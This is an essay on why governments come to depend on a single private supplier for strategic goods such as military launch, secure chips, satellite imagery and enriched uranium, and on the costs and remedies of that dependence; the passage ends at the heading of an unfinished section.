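# Dependence on one private supplier in strategic infrastructure, and how governments have tried to keep a second

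## What it means to depend on one supplier

Governments often rely on one private company for something essential, such as rocket launches, fighter engines, vaccines, satellite links or AI models. In November 2026 the United States was close to that position in military space launch. Only two companies, SpaceX and United Launch Alliance (ULA), had ever flown missions in its national security launch programme (Novelly, 2026, *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"*). On 15 November ULA's new rocket, Vulcan, failed ten minutes into a commercial flight. Smith (2026) called it the company's first total failure in *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails*.

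Defence buying has long raised the question of whether a government should pay to keep a second company in business. People who argue about it often use the same words to mean different things, so the terms need careful definition.

### Suppliers

A sole source is the only firm able to provide what the buyer needs. In early 2023, only Aerojet Rocketdyne could provide the rocket motor for the Javelin anti-tank missile. A single source is a firm that the buyer chooses to use alone, although others exist. A city that orders all its buses from one manufacturer, for example, can switch to another at its next order. American officials have used "sole source" for both situations. An older text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 6--Competition Requirements*, part of the rulebook for US federal purchasing, defines a "sole source acquisition" as any contract that an agency makes after negotiating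 with only one firm, whether or not another firm could have done the work.

Strictly, a monopoly is the only seller in a market, like the water company in most towns. A dominant firm has rivals but sells far more than any of them. SpaceX is a dominant firm. It accounted for 85% of US launches in 2025, according to a Politico report that Political Wire quoted in *Space Force Scrambles as SpaceX Retires Its Major Rocket* (2026). American courts use "monopoly" more loosely. They look for lasting power to control prices or exclude competition, according to a 2008 Department of Justice report that the department later withdrew. They often infer that power from market share. In the case against the aluminium maker Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand thought 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% was doubtful and 33% was too little.

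Market share is a rough guide for a government buyer, who needs to know how many firms can meet a specific need. Many of SpaceX's launches carry its own Starlink satellites, and no rival could bid for those. A firm with a modest market share may still be the only source of a particular satellite or missile.

A second supplier is any other firm able to meet that need, with the same design or a different one. General Electric became one in the 1980s, when the US Air Force began buying its engines for the F-16 fighter alongside Pratt & Whitney's. Dual sourcing means buying the same or an interchangeable item from two producers over the same period, as the Air Force did. In a split award, the buyer divides an order between two bidders, often giving the larger share to the better offer. A funded bet is riskier because the government gives money to a firm that cannot yet supply, such as a company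 whose rocket has never flown, in the hope that it becomes an alternative.

Congress has written a policy of assured access into the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, under which the president is to sustain at least two launch vehicles, or families of vehicles, that can carry any national security satellite. The law doesn't require the vehicles to come from different companies, so one company with two rockets could satisfy it. The Space Force, the branch of the US military that buys launches, goes further in its *Commercial Space Strategy Space Access Resourcing Decisions Annex* and aims for variety in companies, launch sites and supply chains as well. This is meant to reduce the risk of common-cause failure, in which one fault or event disables the main supplier and its backup together. For example, a fault in a shared engine or a hurricane at a shared launch site could ground rockets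 from two different companies.

### How a buyer gets stuck

A government is sometimes the only buyer in a market, which gives it power over suppliers that ordinary customers lack. Such a market is called a monopsony. In the United States, for example, only the Navy buys nuclear submarines. The buyer's power is easy to overuse, because a firm that loses its only possible customer may leave the business for good.

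Lock-in occurs when changing supplier would cost so much that the buyer stays even when a better offer exists. A hospital, for example, may keep an old records system because moving the files would cost more than the new system would save. Under *Part 6* of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation, an agency that needs more of a major system may treat the original supplier as the only one available, even when other firms could do the work. It may do so if a contract with anyone else would probably cause unacceptable delay, or duplicate costs that competition would not recover.

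A locked-in buyer may face hold-up, in which the supplier demands better terms after the buyer has made investments that are useful only with that supplier. Suppose an air force has trained its crews and built its hangars for one type of jet, and the manufacturer then doubles the price of spare parts. The air force cannot easily switch, because its training and hangars are worth little with any other aircraft. Lock-in does not always lead to hold-up. The supplier may want the next contract more than the extra money, or the buyer may have fixed the price of parts before choosing the jet.

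The last term, the learning curve, is the fall in unit cost as a producer's cumulative output grows. Engineers state it as the percentage of unit cost that remains after each doubling of output. On an 80% curve, if the first missile costs $1 million, the second costs $800,000 and the fourth $640,000. A firm that has built 500 missiles will therefore usually quote a lower price than one that has built none, even if the newcomer would be just as cheap after building 500 of its own. Dividing an order between two firms also slows the learning at both.

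### What makes infrastructure strategic

Infrastructure is strategic when the state cannot postpone its need for it, cannot quickly substitute something else, and, if supply stops, bears losses that the supplier does not. By contrast, a ministry that loses its only supplier of office chairs can wait or buy different chairs without much harm in the meantime.

The assured access law illustrates the first condition. It commits the United States to being able to launch its military satellites "whenever such payloads are needed in space", though only "to the maximum extent practicable". A vaccine in an epidemic is more urgent than a replacement satellite, which can wait for months if the old one still works.

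Launch suppliers are slow to replace because rockets are hard to build. Novelly cites a report by the market research firm Quilty Space, which found that established rocket makers typically made first launches two to four years later than planned. New providers then averaged fewer than three launches a year over their first five years. Even a new product from the same supplier may be a poor substitute. SpaceX is phasing out Falcon 9, the rocket on which the US military mostly relies, in favour of the much larger Starship, but many military satellites do not suit Starship, according to the Politico report. So a state can depend on a particular product as well as on a company, and the company can withdraw that product for sound commercial reasons.

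Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *46.803 Policy*, the US government generally acts as a "self-insurer" and takes on many losses itself. After accepting a delivery, it does not usually hold the contractor liable if a defect destroys or damages other government property, and for high-value items the relief also covers the item itself. Exceptions include wilful misconduct by the contractor's managers and losses covered by the contractor's own insurance. The government also keeps the contractor liable wherever it can do so without paying a higher price, which suggests that the general rule exists because contractors would charge for carrying the risk.

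Damage to property is the smaller part of what a state can lose when a supplier fails. If a missile-warning satellite never reaches orbit, the military goes without the warning, and no contract could make a company pay for the consequences. The supplier loses orders and reputation, but it cannot lose more than the company is worth. A firm that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend less on spare capacity and backups than the state would like.

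### Why competition law helps little

Competition law is the usual remedy for monopoly, but American law forbids a firm only from gaining or keeping one by unreasonable methods, such as shutting out rivals without a business justification. It does not ban holding a monopoly or charging high prices, so a company that became the only supplier by winning every contract on price has done nothing illegal.

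Merger control does more, because it can stop two suppliers from becoming one. In *Preserving Competition in the Defense Industry* (2016), the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said that they would sue to block defence mergers that threatened innovation or reduced the options the Pentagon needs, and that they rely on the Pentagon, "often as the only purchaser", to judge a merger's effect on competition. But in 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Pentagon had reviewed only a small fraction of defence mergers because it lacked the capacity, according to *New Guidance For Defense-Sector M&A Review* (Chiow, 2026). Guidance from February 2026 tells merging firms to notify the Pentagon at the same time as the competition authorities, but leaves open how long a review may take and what happens to firms that give notice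 late.

Even with better reviews, merger control can preserve two existing suppliers, but it cannot create a second where there is only one or keep a firm in business without orders. In a consumer market, the choices of many buyers decide which firms survive, and the authorities intervene if a firm breaks the rules. Where the state is the main buyer, its own orders decide which firms survive, so its purchasing rules matter more than its competition law.

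Those rules both promote competition and allow agencies to limit it. The default in the United States is "full and open competition", in which any responsible firm may bid. This creates competition for each contract but does nothing to keep the losing firm available for the next one. Part 6 of the regulation therefore allows an agency to exclude a particular firm from a competition to establish or maintain an alternative supplier, an exception based in the U.S. Code. Acceptable grounds include lower overall costs, readiness for a national emergency and a continuous supply. The head of the agency or a delegate must sign a separate finding for each contract, and if the ground is cost, the finding must estimate the saving and explain the estimate. The exception survived a 2025 overhaul of the regulation under a new number, as a comparison of the texts by Schwabe (2025) shows.

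Another exception tends to favour the incumbent. An agency may limit the number of firms it approaches when its need is so urgent that delay would seriously injure the government. It must still seek offers from as many firms as practicable, and it may not use its own lack of planning as a justification. But in an emergency only one firm may be able to deliver in time, so a state can most easily justify returning to its existing supplier for the needs it cannot postpone.

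### The argument for paying for a second supplier

The case for spending public money on a second supplier requires four premises to be true: rivals won't appear without help, dependence on one supplier is harmful, living with that dependence costs more than ending it, and governments can sustain a second supplier. The third premise compares costs, so it may well be true for some products and not others.

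1. Government buying tends to leave one supplier, and no rival arises unaided. Learning curves and lock-in favour whoever won the last contract, and a loser with no other customers may not survive to bid again. Yet private money does sometimes create rivals: in July 2026, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Space Force adds two startups to military's growing list of national security launch providers*, Impulse Space and Relativity Federal gained the right to compete for military launches.

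2. Relying on that supplier is dangerous. It may raise its prices, it may fail, or its owners may use the state's need to influence what the state does. But the dominant firm can also be the safest one available, and in October 2026 the Space Force moved six national security launches to SpaceX because of trouble with Vulcan, as SatNews reported in *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026).

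3. A second supplier is worth more than it costs. The buyer gains some protection against failure and a stronger hand in negotiations, and perhaps lower prices, in return for paying for a second set of tools, tests and engineers. A sceptic would reply that the costs are certain while the benefits may never arrive, and that the same money might buy more safety as spare stock or as better testing at the first supplier.

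4. Governments can keep or create a second supplier. They can split orders, fund unproven firms, license one company's design to another, or run a plant of their own. The difficulty is that a firm which exists only because the government pays for it may close when budgets tighten, or turn out not to work when the government finally needs it.

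## How government buying leaves one supplier

A government seldom sets out to have only one supplier. It usually holds a competition and chooses the best offer. Some losing bidders then leave the business or merge with rivals. Those that stay must compete against a winner with more experience, whose equipment the government has already tested and built its systems around.

### What happens to the loser

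Lockheed won the contract for the F-22 fighter in 1991, and in 2001 the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin over Boeing to build the F-35, the other advanced American fighter of that generation. Watts and Harrison (2011), in *Sustaining Critical Sectors of the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, argue that the second award showed other manufacturers they might wait decades for another chance to design a fighter. A design team is expensive to keep together, and shareholders have little reason to pay for one that has no work. The Pentagon generally chooses suppliers one programme at a time and rarely considers how each choice will affect the whole industry.

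The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) gives much the same explanation. New programmes are infrequent, and losing bidders leave the market when they can't afford to maintain their design and manufacturing skills until the next one.

Boeing stayed in the fighter business because it was still selling older models, the F-15 and the F/A-18. In March 2025, more than 23 years after losing the F-35 contract, it won the contract for the Air Force's next fighter, the F-47. Northrop Grumman had decided in 2023 not to bid as the lead contractor. A losing bidder can survive a long wait for the next contract, but it needs other orders in the meantime, and many of Boeing's also came from the U.S. government.

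A sole supplier can also lose its skills during a long gap between orders. In 1997 Britain began a programme for a new class of nuclear attack submarine, the Astute. Five or six years later it became clear that no British firm, including the builder, BAE Systems, knew how to finish the design and build it. BAE hired an American shipyard, General Dynamics Electric Boat, which had received contracts worth $52.7 million by late 2003. Watts and Harrison report that the cost of the first three submarines rose from £2 billion to about £3.8 billion, and that the first was about four years late.

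Outside defence, a single contract can determine who supplies most of a market. WIC, a federal nutrition programme for low-income families, accounts for more than half of routine infant formula purchases in the United States, and its contracts often name one manufacturer for a whole state. The winner takes about 84% of that state's market, according to Federal Trade Commission findings that Masoud (2026) cites in *SpaceX and the Evolving Defense-Industrial Problem*. That is more than the programme buys, so the winner must also gain many other customers. In 2022 the manufacturer Abbott closed a factory in Michigan over contamination concerns, and the country ran short of formula. Congress then allowed officials to relax the programme's rules in an emergency, but it kept single-supplier contracts.

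### The advantage of experience

A learning curve can give an established firm a large price advantage. Suppose two equally capable missile makers are on an 80% curve, and one has built 500 missiles while the other has built none. If each firm's first missile costs $1 million, an order for 100 more will cost the experienced firm about $131,000 per missile on average and the newcomer about $327,000. The whole order would cost about $13 million from the experienced firm and nearly $20 million more from the newcomer.

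An official who compares bids for that order alone will choose the experienced firm, and will face a similar choice next time. In practice, the experienced firm's cost advantage is often smaller. Costs on many production lines stop falling well before the 500th unit, and a newcomer may have learned from making similar products for other customers. A new design can also remove much of the older firm's advantage, because both firms then have little experience making it.

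Experience affects reliability as well as price. Frequent launches let a company find faults sooner and build a record that leads buyers to trust it with their most valuable satellites. When the Space Force moved six launches to SpaceX in October 2026, it also added to SpaceX's already large lead in experience over its rival.

### Certification and integration

Competition for a major weapon tends to happen once, at the start. More than 90% of the Pentagon's contract actions are competitive, but these usually account for only 50–60% of its contract spending. For major weapons and equipment, competitive contracts usually make up 15–40% of spending, according to the Department of Defense. Many of the noncompetitive contracts extend ones that firms first won in competition. By then, a second firm would have to build its own tools and pass its own tests, and the Pentagon often judges that the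 savings from competition would not cover the expense.

Suppliers can raise the cost of switching through their designs. If a manufacturer uses proprietary standards to connect the parts of an aircraft, other firms cannot easily make parts that fit. Watts and Harrison describe this as one way a firm that won an open competition later becomes a monopoly supplier.

A certification requirement can shrink a large market to one firm, as happened with secure computer chips. Many companies were making advanced chips in the early 2000s, but American defence and intelligence agencies wanted a factory in the United States that they could trust not to leak their designs or tamper with the chips. In 2004 they began the Trusted Foundry programme by signing a ten-year, $600 million agreement with IBM. (A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other organisations' designs.) The Pentagon later accredited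 dozens of other companies, but IBM remained its only source for the most advanced secure chips. Switching foundries usually means redesigning and retesting a chip, because engineers fit its design to one foundry's manufacturing process.

The government had little power over IBM, because military orders were a tiny part of the chip market. IBM's chip business was losing money, and in October 2014 the company agreed to pay another manufacturer, GlobalFoundries, $1.5 billion to take it over. GlobalFoundries had large American operations, but its owner was an investment fund of the Abu Dhabi government. After a security review, the United States allowed the sale, which closed in July 2015, and the Pentagon arranged to keep buying from the same plants. Then in 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing the next generation of chips because the investment was too large, so the Pentagon's trusted factory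 would no longer make the most advanced chips.

The Pentagon has since put more effort into checking the chips themselves, which would let it use factories it does not fully trust. It has also spent more on trusted factories. In 2023 it signed a new ten-year agreement with GlobalFoundries worth up to $3.1 billion, and in 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced chips for defence and intelligence use. The two companies make different generations of chip, so neither can fully replace the other.

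### The 1993 dinner and the mergers

Falling budgets reduce the number of suppliers faster than any single contract award does. US defence spending fell by more than 15% between 1991 and 1996, after the Cold War ended. In the autumn of 1993 the defence secretary, Les Aspin, invited the heads of the largest contractors to dinner at the Pentagon. Norman Augustine, who ran the aerospace company Martin Marietta, named the dinner "the last supper" the next day and described it in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023).

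Aspin's deputy, William Perry, showed the guests a chart of how many companies the Pentagon expected to be able to support in each of 16 categories of military equipment. The number was one in seven categories and two in six. For example, according to an earlier account by Augustine, quoted by Watts and Harrison, the Pentagon had five suppliers of rocket motors but could afford two, and three makers of bombers but could afford one.

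Perry left the companies to decide among themselves which would survive. "We will stand by and watch it happen," he said later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998). In practice, the Pentagon helped companies merge. When competition officials resisted Martin Marietta's merger with General Electric's aerospace division, Augustine asked Perry to get them to drop their opposition, and the deal went through. The Pentagon also let merging companies charge some of their reorganisation costs to its contracts because it expected larger savings in return. GAO, the congressional auditor, examined seven of the mergers. The companies estimated that they had spent $1.2 billion on reorganising and had cut about 18,000 jobs, according to GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1998). The Pentagon expected to save about $3.3 billion, according to GAO's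 *Defense Contractor Restructuring* (1998).

Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, and Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995. In 1997 Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon bought the defence businesses of Hughes and Texas Instruments. The five largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract spending rose from 21.7% in 1990 to 31.3% in 2000, according to *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020).

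American officials often make the misleading claim that the defense industry shrank from 51 major contractors to five. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, repeated it in its November 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*. Air & Space Forces Magazine explained in 1998 that the 51 were the separate companies that had combined over the previous 14 years into five large firms. The figure therefore leaves out the rest of the industry. One of the five was Litton, an electronics and shipbuilding company, whereas the Pentagon's 2022 list has General Dynamics in its place.

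Counts for each type of equipment are more useful to a buyer. The 1990 and 1998 figures below come from GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998), and the 2020 figures come from the Department of Defense.

| Equipment | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable rockets | 6 | 2 | 2 (omits SpaceX) |
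| Wheeled military vehicles | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Helicopters | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tanks and other tracked vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategic missiles | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Torpedoes | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Most categories ended with two or three companies, and only tracked vehicles fell to one. These numbers don't support a general rule that government buying ends in a single supplier, though they may overstate the government's choice, because a company that makes transport aircraft may be unable to make a fighter.

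The dinner's own effect is also hard to judge. Contractors had been merging since 1986, and with so much less money to spend, the Pentagon could not have kept every firm busy. Augustine argued in 1996 that the real choice was between ten weak companies and two strong ones. He said the merger that created Lockheed Martin had closed 14 million square feet of unneeded factory space and was saving $1.8 billion a year. Perry eventually called the result an "unnecessary, undesirable consolidation", according to The Daily Upside's *Pentagon Says Arms Industry Mergers Pose "National Security Risk"*.

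The connection between budgets and mergers holds more widely. A 2018 study by the Boston Consulting Group found that defence mergers were worth $10–11 billion a year when US defence spending was falling, against $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after 2001. Yet firms also leave when budgets rise. Between the 2015 and 2022 financial years the number of companies with direct Pentagon contracts fell by 19,292, although spending grew by 2.71% a year after inflation, according to a study in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* (2025). Mergers were too few to explain the fall. Many of these companies were presumably small, so their departure is better evidence of how hard it is to work for the Pentagon than of changes in the supply of fighters.

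The government set a limit on the mergers in March 1998, when the Justice Department sued to stop Lockheed Martin from merging with Northrop Grumman. The companies dropped the plan that summer. Jacques Gansler, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said the government should stop any merger that would reduce two competitors to one.

In November 2025 the Pentagon adopted a "two-to-production" standard, which requires at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a programme unless an official grants a waiver (Inside Government Contracts, *From DAS to WAS*, 2025). The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes* describes this as keeping competing suppliers at least until initial production. If the Pentagon then gives all later orders to one of them, the other will be left without orders, like any losing bidder.

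### Satellite imagery: from two suppliers to one and back

In August 2010 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which provides maps and satellite images to the US military, signed contracts with two American companies under a programme called EnhancedView. The agency valued DigitalGlobe's contract at $3.5 billion and GeoEye's at $3.8 billion over ten years (NGA 2010), but it committed to only one year and could then choose whether to renew each year, up to nine times.

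The companies had to plan much further ahead than that. GeoEye was building an $835 million satellite, GeoEye-2, and the agency had agreed to pay up to $337 million of the cost. EnhancedView provided about 41% of GeoEye's revenue in 2011, according to Via Satellite's *GeoEye Mulls Survival Options After Losing NGA EnhancedView Contract* (2012). A GeoEye executive put it at 60–70% of the company's business, according to The Space Review's *EnhancedView's cloudy future*. On either figure, GeoEye could not easily replace the agency with other customers.

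The first cut was about $50 million in the 2012 budget, according to SpaceNews. The administration then proposed cutting EnhancedView's funding from $540 million to $250 million the following year, according to industry sources cited by The Space Review. GeoEye and DigitalGlobe had been discussing a merger since February. On 30 April 2012 the agency told GeoEye that it had no additional money for the new satellite, and four days later GeoEye made a public offer of $792 million for DigitalGlobe, which refused.

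The agency placed the cuts on GeoEye instead of dividing them between its two suppliers. According to SpaceNews, in letters of 22 June it guaranteed GeoEye's service payments for only three months from September and made payments for the following nine months depend on funding. It also withdrew the last $156 million of its contribution to GeoEye-2. DigitalGlobe's payments for the coming year stayed the same. The Senate Armed Services Committee had warned on 4 June that the cuts would lead to one company's collapse or a merger.

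DigitalGlobe and GeoEye agreed to merge in July, and the Justice Department approved the deal in January 2013. That left the government with one American supplier of commercial imagery, down from three originally, though several foreign companies sold similar products, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Justice Department Clears DigitalGlobe-GeoEye Merger*. But the government saved money, as EnhancedView continued with one vendor at about $300 million a year, compared with the $540 million budget before the cuts, according to SpaceNews.

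When competition later returned, it came from new companies. In May 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which operates American spy satellites and had taken over buying commercial imagery, gave contracts to BlackSky, Planet and Maxar, the successor to DigitalGlobe. The agency described the contracts as its largest commercial imagery effort (NRO, 2022). Maxar's was worth up to $3.24 billion over ten years, with a base value of $1.5 billion for the first five, as Edwards (2022) reported in *Maxar Wins Spot on Potential $3.2B NRO EOCL Satellite Imagery Contract*.

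Maxar took the sharpest pictures, Planet photographed most of the Earth's land every day in less detail, and BlackSky could revisit the same place many times a day. The NRO had a wider choice of images than before, but if Maxar's satellites had failed in 2022, the other two companies could have done only part of Maxar's work.

### Uranium enrichment: selling a public monopoly

A government can also create a sole private supplier by selling a public monopoly as one company. Most nuclear reactors need enriched uranium, which contains a higher proportion of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does. The US government enriched uranium itself for decades, by the end at two plants in Kentucky and Ohio. In 1993 it transferred the business to a state-owned company, the US Enrichment Corporation (USEC), and in July 1998 it sold USEC to private investors for about $1.9 billion.

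USEC was then the only company enriching uranium in the United States. It was also the government's sole agent for buying Russian uranium from dismantled nuclear warheads. That uranium supplied roughly half the fuel for American reactors. Controlling both domestic production and the largest source of imports weakened USEC's incentive to keep its American plants open, because it could meet much of its customers' demand with Russian material.

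The plants were also expensive to run because their process, which dated from the 1940s, used far more electricity than the centrifuges of European competitors. USEC stopped enrichment at the Ohio plant in 2001 and at the Kentucky plant in 2013, and it filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. It continued as Centrus, selling mostly uranium that other companies had enriched. The old plants might still have closed under state ownership, but the government would have decided whether to replace them.

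Urenco, a rival supplier owned by the British and Dutch governments and two German utilities, opened a centrifuge plant in New Mexico in 2010. The plant gave American power stations a second supplier, but international agreements restrict Urenco's technology to peaceful purposes. The United States needs enriched uranium without such restrictions to make tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons. The weapons programme therefore could not use Urenco's uranium and had to rely on existing stocks.

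Russia still supplied about a quarter of the enriched uranium for American reactors when Congress banned those imports in May 2024, with waivers possible until the end of 2027. In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded $2.7 billion to rebuild domestic production, split equally among a Centrus subsidiary, a start-up called General Matter and the American arm of Orano, a French company. The department is to pay the companies as they reach agreed milestones.

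Centrus and General Matter are to make a more concentrated fuel for new types of reactor, and Orano is to make the ordinary kind. The three awards therefore support two potential suppliers of the first product and one of the second. The government has promised more dollars to rebuild the industry than it received for USEC in 1998, though the 1998 sum was larger when adjusted for inflation.

### When a better supplier appears

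A dominant supplier may lose its position to a better one, in which case a government might do best to leave the market alone. SpaceX took much of the military launch market from United Launch Alliance, which Boeing and Lockheed Martin had formed in 2006 by combining their rocket businesses. BlackSky and Planet entered satellite imagery when DigitalGlobe was the only American supplier.

The imagery companies had several advantages that a would-be maker of nuclear submarines lacks. They could sell to farmers, insurers and foreign governments as well as American agencies, which helped them raise private money. Their small satellites cost far less than GeoEye-2, so they could start small and replace early models quickly. They could also prove themselves to the government through study contracts, which the NRO gave both companies in 2019, three years before the large awards.

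Where such conditions exist, a buyer can attract many suppliers. In June 2026 NASA selected eight new companies to sell it satellite data and ordered new products from six existing suppliers (Taveau 2026, *NASA Awards Contract for Commercial Satellite Data Acquisition*). Later rounds can reduce the number again. In August 2026 the NRO made three of five companies eligible for follow-on contracts for radar imagery, which can be taken at night and through cloud (Bennet 2026, *Capella Space, ICEYE US & Umbra Lab Receive NRO Radar Commercial Augmentation*).

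Entering the drone market quickly gets harder as the drones become larger and more military. A 2025 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found 222 developers marketing 593 models in the United States, but only 33 of those models were in the Pentagon's two most advanced categories, as Masoud describes. Small drones are cheap to develop and have civilian buyers. Large military drones need lengthy testing and specialised factories, and the government may not order any, so private investors have put most of their money into small ones.

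A new supplier's success does not always leave the buyer with more suppliers to choose from. Masoud argues that SpaceX represents a new form of concentration, in which a company becomes indispensable by growing in commercial markets as well as through government contracts. SpaceX gave the Pentagon an alternative to United Launch Alliance, but by late 2026 the Pentagon was struggling to keep United Launch Alliance as an alternative to SpaceX.

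## The three risks: price, failure and leverage

A buyer with only one supplier faces three risks. The first is price, because the supplier may charge too much. The second is failure, when an accident, a technical fault or a business decision stops the supply. The third is leverage, when the supplier's owners try to influence the buyer by threatening to withhold the product or limit its use.

These risks need different remedies. An air force that checks its supplier's costs may get a fair price, but it would still lose its supply if the factory burned down. A second factory would protect it against the fire, but not against a failure at a chemical plant that supplies both factories.

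### How hold-up raises prices

In a hold-up, the supplier's power comes from what it would cost the buyer to switch. Suppose a valve costs $100 to make and a rival would sell one for $120, but testing the rival's valve for a military aircraft would cost $50,000. If the air force needs only 20 valves, the tests add $2,500 to the cost of each, so the existing supplier can charge up to $2,620 and keep the order. If it needs 5,000 valves, the tests add only $10 each, and the most the supplier can charge falls to $130. If aircraft must stay on the ground during the tests, the air force may pay far more than either figure.

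Hold-up should therefore be worst for specialised parts that the buyer orders in small numbers. In a large weapons programme, the buyer can spread the cost of switching over many units, and the supplier has more future business to lose.

### What the 1990s mergers did to costs

Carril and Duggan used the defence mergers of the 1990s to test whether the Pentagon paid more when it had fewer suppliers. They sorted 4.3 million contract actions from the 1985 to 2001 financial years into 97 categories of goods and services. The data covered almost all unclassified contracts worth at least $25,000.

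Carril and Duggan calculated how much four large mergers would have increased concentration in each category of Pentagon spending, using only the companies' market shares before they merged. Simply comparing concentrated markets with competitive ones would have been misleading, because a company may dominate a market by being better than its rivals. Lockheed and Martin Marietta, for example, had 21.6% and 4.9% of Pentagon spending on guided missiles, so their merger removed a real competitor. In the category for weapons such as guns, Martin Marietta had 20.7% and Lockheed almost nothing, so the merger changed little. If mergers affected Pentagon purchasing, the effect should have been larger for missiles than for guns.

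Their measure of concentration adds the squares of the firms' market shares. It equals 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten equal firms, and a merger of two firms with 10% each raises it by 0.02. They estimated that such a merger would increase the share of spending that the Pentagon awarded without competition, or after only one bid, by about 7 percentage points from an average of 42%. It would also raise the share going to cost-plus contracts, which pay a company's costs plus a fee, by about 5 points from an average of 15%. They found no such increases in the markets that Lockheed Martin's abandoned merger with Northrop Grumman would have affected, which suggests that the completed mergers caused the changes.

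Carril and Duggan found no significant increase in costs, although both changes could be expected to raise them, since a company without rivals can ask for more and a cost-plus contract gives it less reason to economise. Spending fell in the categories the mergers affected most, relative to the others, and contracts there needed fewer changes after signing. They also compared 118 major weapons programmes run by merging companies with 76 run by others. The mergers appeared to raise total programme costs by 1–2% and to slow annual cost growth by about 2 percentage points, but neither difference was statistically significant.

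Their preferred explanation is the government's power as a buyer. The Pentagon is the largest or only customer for many of these products, and a contractor that overcharges it may lose later orders. Sales to the US government made up about 70% of Lockheed Martin's revenue. The mergers may also have cut the companies' costs, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. The Department of Defense also wrote in 2022 that studies had not found a strong link between consolidation and programme prices, though it warned of weaker innovation and more fragile supply chains.

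The finding has limits for a government with only one supplier left. The contract records do not include quantities, so lower spending may partly mean that the Pentagon bought less. They also contain little information about quality, and a company facing less competitive pressure might keep its price the same but do less testing. Above all, the average concentration was only 0.065, equivalent to about 15 firms of equal size. The study mostly measured the loss of one competitor among several, a much smaller change than going from two suppliers to one.

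### TransDigm's spare parts

TransDigm, a Cleveland company, buys manufacturers that are the only source of specialised aircraft parts. It considers up to 400 companies a year and usually buys two or three. As with whole weapons, firms typically compete to supply a part only while the aircraft is in development, TransDigm officials told Pentagon auditors, and the winner is often the only source of spares for decades.

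The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021) covered 107 parts that the Pentagon bought under 153 contracts between January 2017 and June 2019. TransDigm said it was the only manufacturer of 94 of them. The auditors counted any profit above 15% of cost as excessive and found at least $20.8 million of excess profit on 150 contracts. TransDigm received $38.3 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Defense Briefing* (2022), so the Pentagon paid more than twice what the auditors thought reasonable.

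The Intercept (2019) reported that an earlier audit had found excess profit on 46 of 47 TransDigm parts. The company refunded the $16.1 million involved, but the chair of a 2022 U.S. House of Representatives hearing complained that it had not changed its behaviour.

TransDigm denied any wrongdoing. It also objected to measuring profit as a percentage of cost instead of revenue, according to BloombergQuint's *TransDigm Faulted at Pentagon for $21 Million in Excess Profits*. The largest excess profit was 3,851% of cost, or 97% of the price, but the dollar amount is the same either way. A better objection is that the auditors took their 15% limit from rules for research contracts, and none of the contracts they examined was for research. TransDigm's officials said that aerospace companies usually earn 8–22%, but even the top of that range doesn't explain profits of more than 1,000% on some parts.

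The Pentagon's buyers could rarely see these profits. They asked for cost data on 26 parts and received it for two. The law required TransDigm to provide certified data only for contracts above a threshold, which rose from $750,000 to $2 million in 2018. More than 95% of its Pentagon contracts fell below it. The buyers usually compared the price with what the Pentagon had paid before. In January 2018, for example, an official accepted the price of a quick-disconnect coupling because it had not changed since the previous May. The auditors later calculated that the excess profit on the coupling was about 1,700% of cost.

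Prices also tended to rise when TransDigm took over a manufacturer. Of the 46 parts with a usable price history, 44 cost more at the first purchase after the takeover, and the prices of 31 of those had risen faster than before. The auditors did not adjust for other possible causes, such as more expensive materials.

The Pentagon had much less of the buyer power here that may have protected it after the 1990s mergers. Thirteen of the 19 TransDigm businesses in the audit made about a tenth or less of their sales directly to the Pentagon, though they also sold parts to aircraft manufacturers that supplied it. The orders were also small, with 43% of the contracts covering 25 parts or fewer. As in the valve example, the cost of switching suppliers is hard to recover on such small orders.

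A second manufacturer would probably have lowered the price of some parts, and the Pentagon's supply agency has been trying to reverse-engineer some. But for an order of 25 couplings, testing a new supplier's product might cost more than the overcharge. The agency awarded 16 of the 153 contracts competitively, but the auditors' figures imply that at least 13 of those still produced excess profit. A legal right to see a supplier's costs would be cheaper than a second production line and would cover many more parts. The Pentagon asked Congress for stronger powers to obtain cost data, but Congress left the proposals out of the defence act for 2021.

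A dominant supplier can also charge well above its own costs and still be cheaper than the companies it replaced. Rainer Zitelmann makes this kind of argument about SpaceX in the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that’s not a problem* (2026). He accepts that SpaceX charges a large markup on launches, but argues that the hope of such profits encourages entrepreneurs to take great risks, and that rivals will end its dominance as they ended Nokia's and Kodak's. *A Plan B for space?* (Ben-Itzhak, 2026) reports that launch costs have fallen by almost 70% in some cases since NASA turned to commercial providers. On price alone, the US government may well be better off with a dominant SpaceX than it was before. But a government may have no other way to launch a satellite while it waits for a better rival, whereas Nokia's customers could already buy other phones.

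### The black powder mill

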